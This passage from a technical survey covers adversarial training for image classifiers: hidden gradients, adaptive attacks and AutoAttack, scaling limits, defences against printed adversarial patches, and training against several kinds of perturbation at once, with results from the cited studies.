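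A low maximum loss still guarantees a correct answer. But when the maximum is high, training may focus on images that the network already classifies correctly. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise a wrong label's score minus the true label's score, with a separate search for each wrong label, or nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. Networks trained this way were about as robust as those from standard methods, and their robustness did not decline late in training. This supports the researchers' diagnosis but does not prove that the mismatch causes the decline in ordinary PGD training.

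### Hidden gradients

An attack that follows gradients can fail even when the classifier is not robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Changes big enough to cross a rounding threshold can still fool the classifier, but PGD can't use the gradient to find them.

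Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a way round each:

- Some include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.
- Others change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages over many random draws, as for a printed patch.
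- A few run a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

They tried these attacks on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four to 0%. The PGD training of Mądry's group, one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

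Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients: a single-step attack works better than one with many steps; an attacker without access to the weights does better than one who has them; unlimited changes to the image do not bring accuracy down to zero; random guessing finds errors that PGD misses; and a larger budget does not help the attacker. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that the absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is sound, as many researchers had assumed it did, because some defences hide their gradients without showing all the signs.

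### Adaptive attacks and a standard test

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test against adaptive attacks, yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, most of which turned out to add no robustness. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence instead of using one built for the defence being tested.

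Several of the thirteen defenses combined a new idea with adversarial training, and many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to weak attacks during training. If the new component makes the inner search fail, the network trains on images that are not really adversarial, and a stronger attack later succeeds.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" also argues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. Researchers still need a common test to compare hundreds of networks, and they usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and needs no manual tuning. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by this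 measure. AutoAttack overestimates robustness much less often than plain PGD, but it isn't designed around any particular defence, so its figures are still upper bounds on true robustness.

Methods can rank differently under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module to an 18-layer network and trained it with ten-step PGD. The module raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Two older modules they also tested beat the network without a module by 0.9 and 2.2 points under PGD, but did slightly worse than it under AutoAttack.

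### More images, larger networks and a predicted ceiling

In recent RobustBench data, the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is 75.28%, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 networks for this setting that were published between 2018 and 2024, and their average accuracy was 53.44%. The best results have improved largely through scale.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and networks need many more to learn to resist attacks, so researchers add images made by image generators. Earlier researchers used up to 50 million of these. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images mixed with real ones. It reached 73.71%, compared with the previous record of 71.07%. The network that reached 75.28% has the same basic architecture.

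A smaller network trained on more images can outperform a larger one trained with a similar amount of computation. One with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, about a point higher than an earlier record holder with 267 million weights. More realistic generated images also led to a lower loss for the same amount of computation.

To see how far scale could go, Bartoldson's group trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

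L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on test images, which mixes clean and attacked performance. With the N and D of their best network, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.48. Three quarters of the loss is therefore in the constant, which no amount of scaling reduces. The other two terms shrink slowly. Halving both would take about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, or some 370 times the computation.

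A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, which is the highest the formula predicts. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed, and would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time about 3,000 years. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, and the estimate assumes today's training methods and one family of convolutional networks, so a better method could change the formula's constants.

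The human accuracy figure comes from three members of the research team, who labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly. The team used GPT-4's answers to help judge which images were invalid, and rejected 727 of the 2,629 because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. For about four in ten of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

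These 727 images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, because a person would no longer give them the original label. A budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some 32 × 32 pixel images show. This explains at least part of the predicted ceiling, but not the whole gap between the network and humans. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, a gap of 17 percentage points.

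## Adversarial training against patches

PGD training with a budget of 8/255 prepares a network for small changes to each pixel, but a sticker can turn a black pixel white, a change about 32 times that budget. Wu and colleagues found that training for small changes gives little protection against stickers. They kept the training loop but replaced its search for the worst small change with a search for the worst patch. Most later work changes how that search chooses the patch's position and content.

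### Norm-bounded defences against stickers

Wu and colleagues tested two defences developed for norm-bounded perturbations, PGD training and randomised smoothing. Their PGD training included a version that started with a budget of 4/255 and doubled it in stages, because training made no progress when it started at 16/255. Randomised smoothing trains the network on noisy images. To classify an image, it adds random noise to many copies, 1,000 in these tests, and outputs the label that the network gives most often.

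The attacks were the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues and the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, both simulated on digital images. The face-recognition network classified photographs of ten people and labelled 98.9% of unaltered ones correctly. Against the frames, every PGD-trained version fell below 40% accuracy once the attack was strong enough, and the most robust versions labelled fewer than 70% of unaltered faces correctly. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

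The defences did better on stop signs. After 1,000 attack steps, an ordinary network recognised 25% of the signs, compared with 42.5% for the best PGD-trained network and 62.5% for the best smoothed network.

The defences might have failed because norm-bounded perturbations are so hard to learn that the training doesn't work even against them, or because the training works but prepares the network for the wrong set of attacks. To find out which, Wu's group tested the same defences against the perturbations they were built for. The PGD-trained network had classified 42.5% of stop signs correctly under the stickers. Under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, it classified 86.8% of all sign images correctly, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary network. On faces, the gap between the two kinds of attack was larger for smoothing. The best smoothed network kept 83.0% accuracy under an L2-bounded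 attack that left an ordinary network with 3.2%, but the frames had reduced the accuracy of smoothed networks to below 20%.

The sign figures come from different sets of images, since only stop signs had stickers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 44 percentage points. The defences resisted the attacks they were trained on reasonably well, and the mismatch between those attacks and the stickers is the better explanation.

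### A grey rectangle, then PGD

For their own training, Wu's group used what they call the rectangular occlusion attack, in which the attacker can place a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern.

The obvious way to find the worst rectangle is to try every position, run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at each one, and keep the result with the highest loss. A 7 × 7 square has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions on a 32 × 32 traffic sign image. With 30 PGD steps per position, and one forward and one backward pass per step, the search takes 40,560 passes for a single training image.

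The researchers split the search into two stages:

1. Place a plain mid-grey rectangle at each position in turn, compute the loss, and keep the position where it is highest.
2. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position only.

The first stage needs only a forward pass for each position, because it doesn't change the rectangle's grey pixels. In the second stage, each pixel value starts at mid-grey and may move by up to half the brightness range in either direction, so it can reach any value from black to white.

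To save more time, the program skips some positions. The appendix gives a stride of 2 for traffic signs, so the square moves two pixels at a time and the number of positions that fit inside the image drops to 13 × 13 = 169. The stride for faces is 5.

A faster variant uses the gradient to decide which positions are worth trying. One forward and one backward pass on the unaltered image give the gradient of the loss for every pixel. For each possible rectangle, the program adds up the squared gradients of the pixels inside:

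S(rectangle) = Σ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² over all i in the rectangle

It then tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the largest sums, ten for signs and 30 for faces. The sum is only a rough guide, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and a patch is a large change. Computing the actual loss at these positions corrects some of the sum's errors.

| Search for a 7 × 7 square, 30 PGD steps | Passes to find the position | Passes to fill the square | Total |
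|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at every position | included in the next column | 40,560 | 40,560 |
| Grey square at every position | 676 | 60 | 736 |
| Grey square at every second position | 169 | 60 | 229 |
| Grey square at the ten positions with the largest gradients | 12 | 60 | 72 |

The two-stage search takes 55 times less computation than the full search, even without skipping positions, and the gradient variant takes more than 560 times less. On larger images, finding the position takes most of the computation. A 70 × 70 square has 961 possible positions on a 224 × 224 face image even with a stride of 5, so finding the position takes almost ten times as many passes as 50 steps of PGD.

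However, Li and Ji (2021) point out in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* that the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst one for the finished pattern. A grey rectangle can do little except hide part of the image, whereas a computed pattern can also add misleading features, even in a corner with nothing to hide. Searching with a grey rectangle may therefore favour positions on top of the object. In the examples from Wu's group, the rectangles landed on the eyes and upper lip, and the researchers note that the faces also became harder for people to recognise.

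Li and Ji instead trained a second network to output a pattern and a position together, and compared the two attacks on ordinary networks. With patches covering 2% of a face photograph, their attack fooled the network in 76.4% of cases and the grey search in 64.5%. At 10%, roughly the size Wu's group used for faces, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. On traffic signs, with patches covering 5% of the image, their attack succeeded in 91.3% of cases and the grey search in 89.4%. The grey search is therefore nearly as effective as Li and Ji's attack at the patch sizes used in the original experiments, at least against networks without defences.

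### How much occlusion training gained

After training on these attacks, the best network recognised 90.5% of stop signs under 1,000 steps of the sticker attack. The best result with the gradient variant was 84%. The real stickers are a group of small rectangles at fixed places, so the network resisted an attack somewhat different from the one used in training.

If 36 of the 40 test signs are still classified correctly under attack, the true rate for signs of that kind could plausibly be between about 76% and 97%. The 90.5% figure is not a whole number of signs out of 40, so it must be an average over several runs, but those runs all use the same 40 signs.

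The 90.5% is also the best of 16 results. Wu and colleagues trained with two rectangle shapes, both kinds of position search, and 7, 20, 30 or 50 PGD steps. Accuracy under the stickers ranged from 71% to 90.5% and averaged 81.5%. More steps did not reliably help. With the 7 × 7 square and the grey search at every second position, 7 steps gave 85%, 20 gave 79%, 30 gave 90.5% and 50 gave 88.5%. All 16 results are above the 62.5% of the best smoothed network, so the advantage of training on patches is much better established than its exact size.

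The gain came with some loss of clean accuracy. The ordinary network correctly classified 98.7% of all the signs in the validation set, compared with 92.5% for the network that did best under attack and 95.8% for its counterpart from the gradient variant.

The face experiments used more test images and also varied the size of the patch. This table gives accuracy under universal patches like the toaster sticker, placed at random:

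| Training | 5% of the image covered | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| PGD, norm-bounded | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Occlusion, 100 × 50 rectangle | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

The norm-bounded defences did worse than no defence against small patches on faces. Occlusion training almost removed the effect of patches covering up to 15% of the image, although the rectangle used in training covered only 10%. Its accuracy collapsed when patches covered between 20% and 25%. Anyone training such a network has to guess the size of the attacker's largest patch, and a wrong guess can remove most of the protection.

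These tests used weaker attacks than the training did. The sticker attack did not optimize where the stickers went. The patches in the table were computed for a whole group of faces, which Rao and colleagues object to because a patch made for a specific image is a stronger attack. The training tries to raise accuracy under the worst rectangle for each image, and that accuracy is therefore likely to be lower than these figures.

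*FACESEC* (2021) applied occlusion training to five face-recognition networks, each of which distinguished 100 people. On the type of network Wu's group had used, accuracy stayed above 70% under both eyeglass frames and stickers. But a new attack, a face mask printed with a grid of coloured cells, still fooled four of the five networks more than 70% of the time. On the fifth, the mask's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, although that network remained much weaker against the frames. A mask hides the lower half of the face, so it probably falls outside the set of attacks used in training. The differences between networks are harder to explain, and they mean that a good result on one is not enough to recommend the method for another.

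### Moving the patch while computing it

Rao and colleagues avoid the grey rectangle by improving the position and the content of the patch together. Their search starts with random pixels at a random position and then repeats two operations:

1. Move every value in the patch a small step up or down, according to the sign of its gradient, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the loss with the patch shifted two pixels up, down, left and right. If the best shift raises the loss, move the patch there together with its content.

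For example, suppose the loss is 1.2 at the current position and would be 1.1 after a shift up, 1.5 down, 1.2 left and 1.3 right. The patch moves down, unless that would take it into the protected centre of the image, in which case it stays where it is. The program evaluates each position using the patch's current pattern, which answers Li and Ji's objection. However, the search is greedy, so it can stop at a position where every neighbour gives a lower loss, even though a more distant position would give a higher one.

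Trying all four directions takes four extra forward passes per step, while trying one chosen at random takes only one. After the last step, the program may return either the final patch or the one that produced the highest loss at any step.

The researchers found it necessary to protect the central 10 × 10 pixels, because accuracy dropped considerably when they did not, for example in a network trained on patches of random noise. Each training batch consists half of unaltered images and half of patched ones, so the objective adds an ordinary loss to the worst-case loss:

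min over w of { E [ max over m, d of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d; w), y) ] + E [ L(f(x; w), y) ] }

Rao's group trained small 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with patches of 8 × 8 pixels and 25 steps of the search per image. They then attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,273 traffic signs much harder than in training, with 30 attempts of 100 steps and three attempts of 1,000 steps on each image. An image counted as an error if any of the 33 attempts succeeded. The attack in this table searches all four directions:

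| Patches in training | CIFAR-10 error, unaltered | CIFAR-10 error, attacked | GTSRB error, unaltered | GTSRB error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random noise, random position | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Computed, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Computed, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Computed, search in one random direction | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
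| Computed, search in all four directions | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training on images partly covered with noise gives almost no protection on CIFAR-10, so training has to use computed patterns in varied positions. The positions matter because, on traffic signs, training with computed patches near one corner led to more errors than training with noise in random positions.

Position matters to the attacker for the same reason. Against the ordinary sign network, patches fixed near the corner produced an error of 12.5%, compared with 95.4% for patches in random positions. The random attack does well partly because its 33 attempts start in 33 different places. To map this effect on larger images, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pastes ten ready-made patches, in three sizes, at every second position of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Researchers can then test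 a defence at its weakest spots instead of at the centre or in a corner.

Adversarial training raised clean error only for the CIFAR-10 network trained with a fixed patch position, and by only 0.4 points. Rao and colleagues suspect that patched images lie far enough from ordinary ones that training on them does not interfere with classifying ordinary images. This bears on the broader question of how much robustness reduces accuracy on clean images.

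### Longer attacks and equal budgets

The robust errors in the table are high partly because the attack was long. Rao's group show what a shorter test would have missed. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network trained on random positions with patches that also stayed at random positions, and varied only the number of steps:

| Attack steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
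| Robust error | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |

The error hardly changes up to 50 steps but then more than triples, so a tester who stops at 50 might wrongly conclude that the attack has found everything it can. With 100 steps, increasing the number of attempts from three to 30 also raised the error, from 18.1% to 33.0%. The ordinary network's error was already 96.9% after ten steps, so the training has at least made successful patches much harder to find. But many still exist, and an attacker who computes a patch in advance has time to run 1,000 steps.

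A weak attack also hides differences between networks. Under an attack with 50 steps, three attempts and full position search, the network trained on random positions had an error of 25.7%, and the one trained with search in all four directions had 24.4%. Under the long attack, their errors were 63.3% and 45.1%. The 45.1% is probably too low as well, because the error in the table above was still rising steeply between 500 and 1,000 steps.

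The position search also takes time that the program could spend on the content. Rao and colleagues therefore trained another set of networks with 50 forward passes per image for every method. The attack was again the long one with full position search:

| Position search in training | Steps on the content | CIFAR-10 robust error | GTSRB robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random position | 50 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
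| One random direction | 25 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| All four directions | 10 | 56.5% | 23.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the simplest method performs best by a wide margin. Increasing its steps from 25 to 50 cut its error from 63.3% to 35.7%, a larger reduction than any kind of position search had achieved.

The budgets are equal only in forward passes. Each step on the content also needs a backward pass, so the random-position method used 100 passes in total, compared with 75 and 60 for the others. But position search did worse even with more passes. With 25 steps in all four directions, it used 150 passes and still had an error of 45.1%. On CIFAR-10, optimizing the patch's content for more steps at a random position therefore helped training more than spending some of those steps on choosing the position.

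The result is the opposite on GTSRB, where the search in one random direction is ahead by almost ten points. The random-position method got worse on these traffic signs when its steps doubled, from 16.4% to 20.0%. Rao's group trained only one network for each setting, so chance may explain some of these differences. Signs may also have fewer dangerous positions than the varied objects in CIFAR-10, which would make finding them more valuable, but the group did not test this. For a new classifier, it is sensible to run enough steps on the patch's content first and add a position search only if it helps on that dataset.

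### Universal patches and a changing pool

All of this training uses a separate patch for each image, but an attacker who prints a patch usually wants a universal one, which works across many images. Rao and colleagues tested their training against universal patches computed for one target label on CIFAR-10. The error was 74.8% for an ordinary network and 9.1% for the network trained with full position search, hardly more than that network's error on clean images.

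Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, train against universal patches directly. This changes the order of the operations in the objective:

min over w of max over p of E [ L(f(paste(p, x, r); w), y) ]

Here p is the patch, x an image with label y, and r the random position. The maximum is now outside the average, so one patch has to raise the loss over the whole dataset.

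A good universal patch takes many steps to compute because each step uses only a few of the images. Metzen's group used 2,500 steps in their tests. The best patch also depends on the model's weights, so it changes slightly after every weight update. Computing a new patch from scratch each time would make training thousands of times slower.

Several shortcuts reduce the computation, but each has a weakness. A program can compute a set of patches once, but the network may learn to resist only those. It can compute a patch for each batch in a few steps from a random start, but that may be too few to produce a strong patch. It can also keep one patch and improve it by a single step at each weight update. This takes little computation because small weight changes leave the old patch nearly right, but the network becomes good at resisting that one patch and similar ones.

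Meta adversarial training keeps a pool of 1,000 patches and lets all of them change. Each patch in the pool has its own target label and its own step size, both fixed at the start, so that the patches do not all converge on the same weakness. Each begins as a shrunken training image of its target class. For every training image, the program does the following:

1. Draw five patches from the pool, each with a random position, and keep the one that gives the highest loss on this image.
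2. Improve a copy of it with five gradient steps towards its target label.
3. Update the network's weights on the image with the improved copy pasted in.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved copy.

If a pixel of the stored patch has the value 0.40 and the five steps raise it to 0.60 in the copy, the new stored value is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. The five steps adapt the copy to one image, so moving the stored patch only part of the way toward the copy keeps it from fitting that image too closely. Over many images, the stored patch becomes a starting point from which a few steps produce a strong attack on the current network. The averaging rule comes from meta-learning, a field concerned with finding good starting points for later training.

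Metzen and colleagues tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images, with patches of 24 × 24 pixels. That is 14% of the image, more than twice the share in the experiments of Rao's group. They ran four kinds of attack with many settings and report the lowest accuracy:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal patch from a random start | Lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks |
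|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| A new patch for each image, five steps | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| One patch for the whole batch, five steps | 58% | 7% | 6% |
| One patch, improved by one step per update | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| Pool of 1,000 patches | 59% | 56% | 53% |

The network trained on a single evolving patch shows why the researchers needed several attacks. It looks fairly robust to universal patches that start from random pixels, but its accuracy falls to 9% when the attack starts from a piece of an ordinary image. Training with the pool has a similar problem if the pool's patches start as random pixels instead of training images. Accuracy is then 56% under the random-start attack but 23% under the worst one. The other components matter less. Using one gradient step instead of five lowers the worst accuracy from 53% to 45%, drawing one patch instead of five lowers it to 48%,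 and dropping the target labels lowers it to 50%.

An attack can also fail because the defence hides its gradients, so Metzen's group added an attack that uses no gradients. Under this attack, the network trained on the pool kept 56.9% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network.

The result for image-specific patches seems to contradict the success of Rao and colleagues against universal ones, but the settings probably explain much of the difference. Metzen's group started each image-specific patch from random pixels and updated it for only five steps, compared with 25 per image for Rao's group. They drew the step size from between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. For half of the images, the step was smaller than about 0.003, so five steps could change a value by at most 0.016, or about 4 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Those patches were still almost pure noise when the network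 trained on them. Small steps don't cause this problem in the pool, where each patch keeps part of its progress from one image to the next. The comparison therefore shows that a pool is better than very short searches from scratch, but not that image-specific training fails against universal patches in general.

The 53% figure is also for a weaker attacker than the one Rao's group assumed. This attacker uses the same patch on every image and places it at random, whereas the group's attacker chooses the patch and its position for each image.

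Training with the pool took about two days on one graphics processor, an hour more than image-specific training with the same number of steps. Ordinary training took 11 hours. Metzen and colleagues also used a smaller pool to train a traffic-light detector, which they measured by average precision, a standard score for detection. Patches covering 0.45% of the picture cut the score of a detector with ordinary training from 0.41 to 0.09, mostly by making it report traffic lights that did not exist. After training with a pool of patches that started as pieces of real images, the detector scored 0.38 under attack.

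### Patches from a generator

A network can also learn to produce the patches. *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) trains a generator that turns random numbers and a target label into a finished patch in less than a second. Computing a comparable patch step by step took several minutes. Vax-a-Net stores the generator's weights and makes patches from them, instead of storing a pool of patches as Metzen's group does.

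The generator first trains for 500 rounds against a fixed classifier, until about 80% of its patches succeed. After that, the generator and the classifier take turns training, batch by batch. The program cuts each patch into a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image, and pastes it in a random place.

The classifier's loss has three parts, which cover patched images, unaltered images, and real images of the class that the patch imitates, the last of which counts double. Without this third part, a classifier trained against "toaster" patches could lower its loss by never predicting "toaster". The third part may overcorrect slightly. One of the networks, VGG-19, went from 61.6% to 90.8% accuracy on unaltered images of the ten attacked classes, which suggests that it now predicts those labels more readily.

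Gittings and colleagues started from networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, so the defence took only two to three hours to add. They tested it with universal patches from two published attacks, again in random positions. The results below are for the method of Brown and colleagues:

| Network and size of patch | Accuracy without the defence | With it, patch computed on the original network | With it, patch computed on the defended network |
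|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 10% of the image | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| VGG-19, 25% | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 10% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 25% | 2.3% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

The last column matters most, because an attacker may know about the defence. Most of VGG-19's apparent robustness to large patches disappears when the attacker computes the patches on the defended network. The remaining gains over no defence are still large, and the defence did not reduce clean accuracy, which rose from 78.8% to 80.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2.

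*IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, divides defences against patches into certified defences, methods that detect and remove the patch, and robust training. Gittings and colleagues compared their own defence with two methods that try to remove the patch. With the removal methods, VGG-19 had an accuracy of 12.0% and 23.2% under patches covering 10% of the image, even though the patches were computed on the undefended network, without accounting for the removal step. These methods also cut its accuracy on unpatched images by about 20 points.

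The researchers also printed a patch that imitates a pot pie and took 126 photographs of it on or near objects of 47 kinds. The original VGG network labelled 84 of the photographs "pot pie" and nine correctly. After the defence, the counts were five and 71. Gittings and colleagues report this as a drop in the attack's success rate from 90.3% to 6.6%, but those rates leave out photographs that received some other wrong label, of which there were 33 before the defence and 50 after it. The defended network rarely gave the label the attacker wanted, but it labelled only 56% of all the photographs correctly.

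## Training on one kind of attack and facing another

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the attacks that its inner search can produce, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within that set. Networks trained on small changes to every pixel were weak against stickers, and there are other ways to leave the set that a defender had in mind:

- The patch can be much larger than the ones used in training.
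- It can have another shape, like a printed face mask.
- There can be several patches, like the group of stickers on the stop sign.
- The attacker can recolour the whole image, for example by shifting every green towards yellow.
- They can rotate, shift or warp it.
- A computed pattern can cover a whole object, such as a person's clothes.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far training on one attack protects against others. They trained a separate 50-layer network on each attack, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and chose attack sizes that people noticed about equally often. The table gives accuracy under each attack:

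| Attack used in training | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| L∞ | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| L2 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Warping | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
| Recolouring | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

Training on warping or recolouring gives almost no protection against other kinds of attack. L2 training carries over best, but a classifier trained this way still labelled only 12.3% of images correctly under all of these attacks and a fifth one that alters the image in its compressed JPEG form.

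### Training on several attacks at once

If the defender can list the likely attacks, the program can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of doing this. Both run a separate search in each attack set A₁, …, Aₙ. Average-loss training then updates the weights on all n attacked images:

min over w of E [ (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in Aᵢ(x) of L(f(x′; w), y) ]

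Worst-loss training uses only the attacked image with the highest loss:

min over w of E [ max over i of max over x′ in Aᵢ(x) of L(f(x′; w), y) ]

The worst-loss formula describes an attacker who picks the most harmful kind of attack for each image. If training uses the average loss across attacks instead, a network can make up for a weakness against one attack by doing well on the others. With either formula, the computation needed for the search grows in proportion to the number of attack sets.

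Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed a single search across all the sets in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They used three norms: L∞, L2 and L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. At every step, the program does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest under that norm, and project the result back into that norm's set.
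3. Compute the loss of the three candidates and continue from the highest.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 and the candidates raise it to 1.3 for L∞, 1.2 for L2 and 1.5 for L1. The search continues from the L1 candidate, but at the next step the L2 candidate may have the highest loss. Separate searches can't switch between norms in this way. The combined search also needs only one gradient per step, because all three candidates start from the same image.

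Maini's group tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. With the L1 budget, an attacker can change 12 of an image's 3,072 values from black to full brightness. The L1 attack is the most like a patch of the three, although an 8 × 8 patch on a mid-grey background could change the image by an L1 distance of up to 96.

| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
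|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average loss | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Combined search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The last column counts an image only if the network withstood every attack on it. The combined search is 6.4 points ahead of average-loss training in that column, and only 2.7 points behind the network trained on L∞ alone against L∞ attacks. The L1 network does badly even against L1 attacks because it learned to resist the gradient-based version but not versions that use no gradients.

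Worst-loss training has the right objective but did worse than average-loss training here. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, worst-loss training did better, with 42.1% against 34.9%. The combined search reached 58.4%. Maini's group concludes that the two simpler methods often produce a poor balance between the attacks, and that which method does so depends on the dataset.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

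Even a perfect search may not be enough, because resisting one attack can prevent a classifier from resisting another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a toy problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is slightly above zero for label +1 and slightly below zero for label −1.

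With 10,000 weak features, an average of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the weak features is typically around +300 or −300, give or take 100. The sign of the sum is therefore the correct label 99.9% of the time. Two attacks are possible:

- An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature, which moves the sum from +300 to −300. The strong feature hardly changes.
- An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spending the same budget on the weak features would move their sum only from 300 to 298.

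A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the L∞ attack, and one that uses only the sum of the weak features resists the L1 attack, but no classifier can resist both. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features add up to −300 may be a +1 example after the L∞ attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack. The two cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The error rates under the two attacks must therefore add up to at least 100%, so on average the classifier can do no better than one that always answers +1.

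Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between L∞ changes and rotations or shifts, which can move the strong feature to an unexpected place. They note that real images are far more complicated than this toy data, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

Their measurements show a smaller loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on L∞ changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained only on L1 changes kept 66.2% under L1 attack. A single network that matched both might withstand both attacks on 66.2% of images. Worst-loss training reached 61.1% and average-loss training 59.4%. Both of these networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and the researchers suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

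On MNIST, training on all three norms also produced hidden gradients. The network learned to ignore any pixel darker than a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, and an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise them above the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can, but the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change, because it is zero below the threshold. The network therefore looked robust to L1 and L2 attacks during training, but its accuracy fell to about 50% under attacks that use no gradients.

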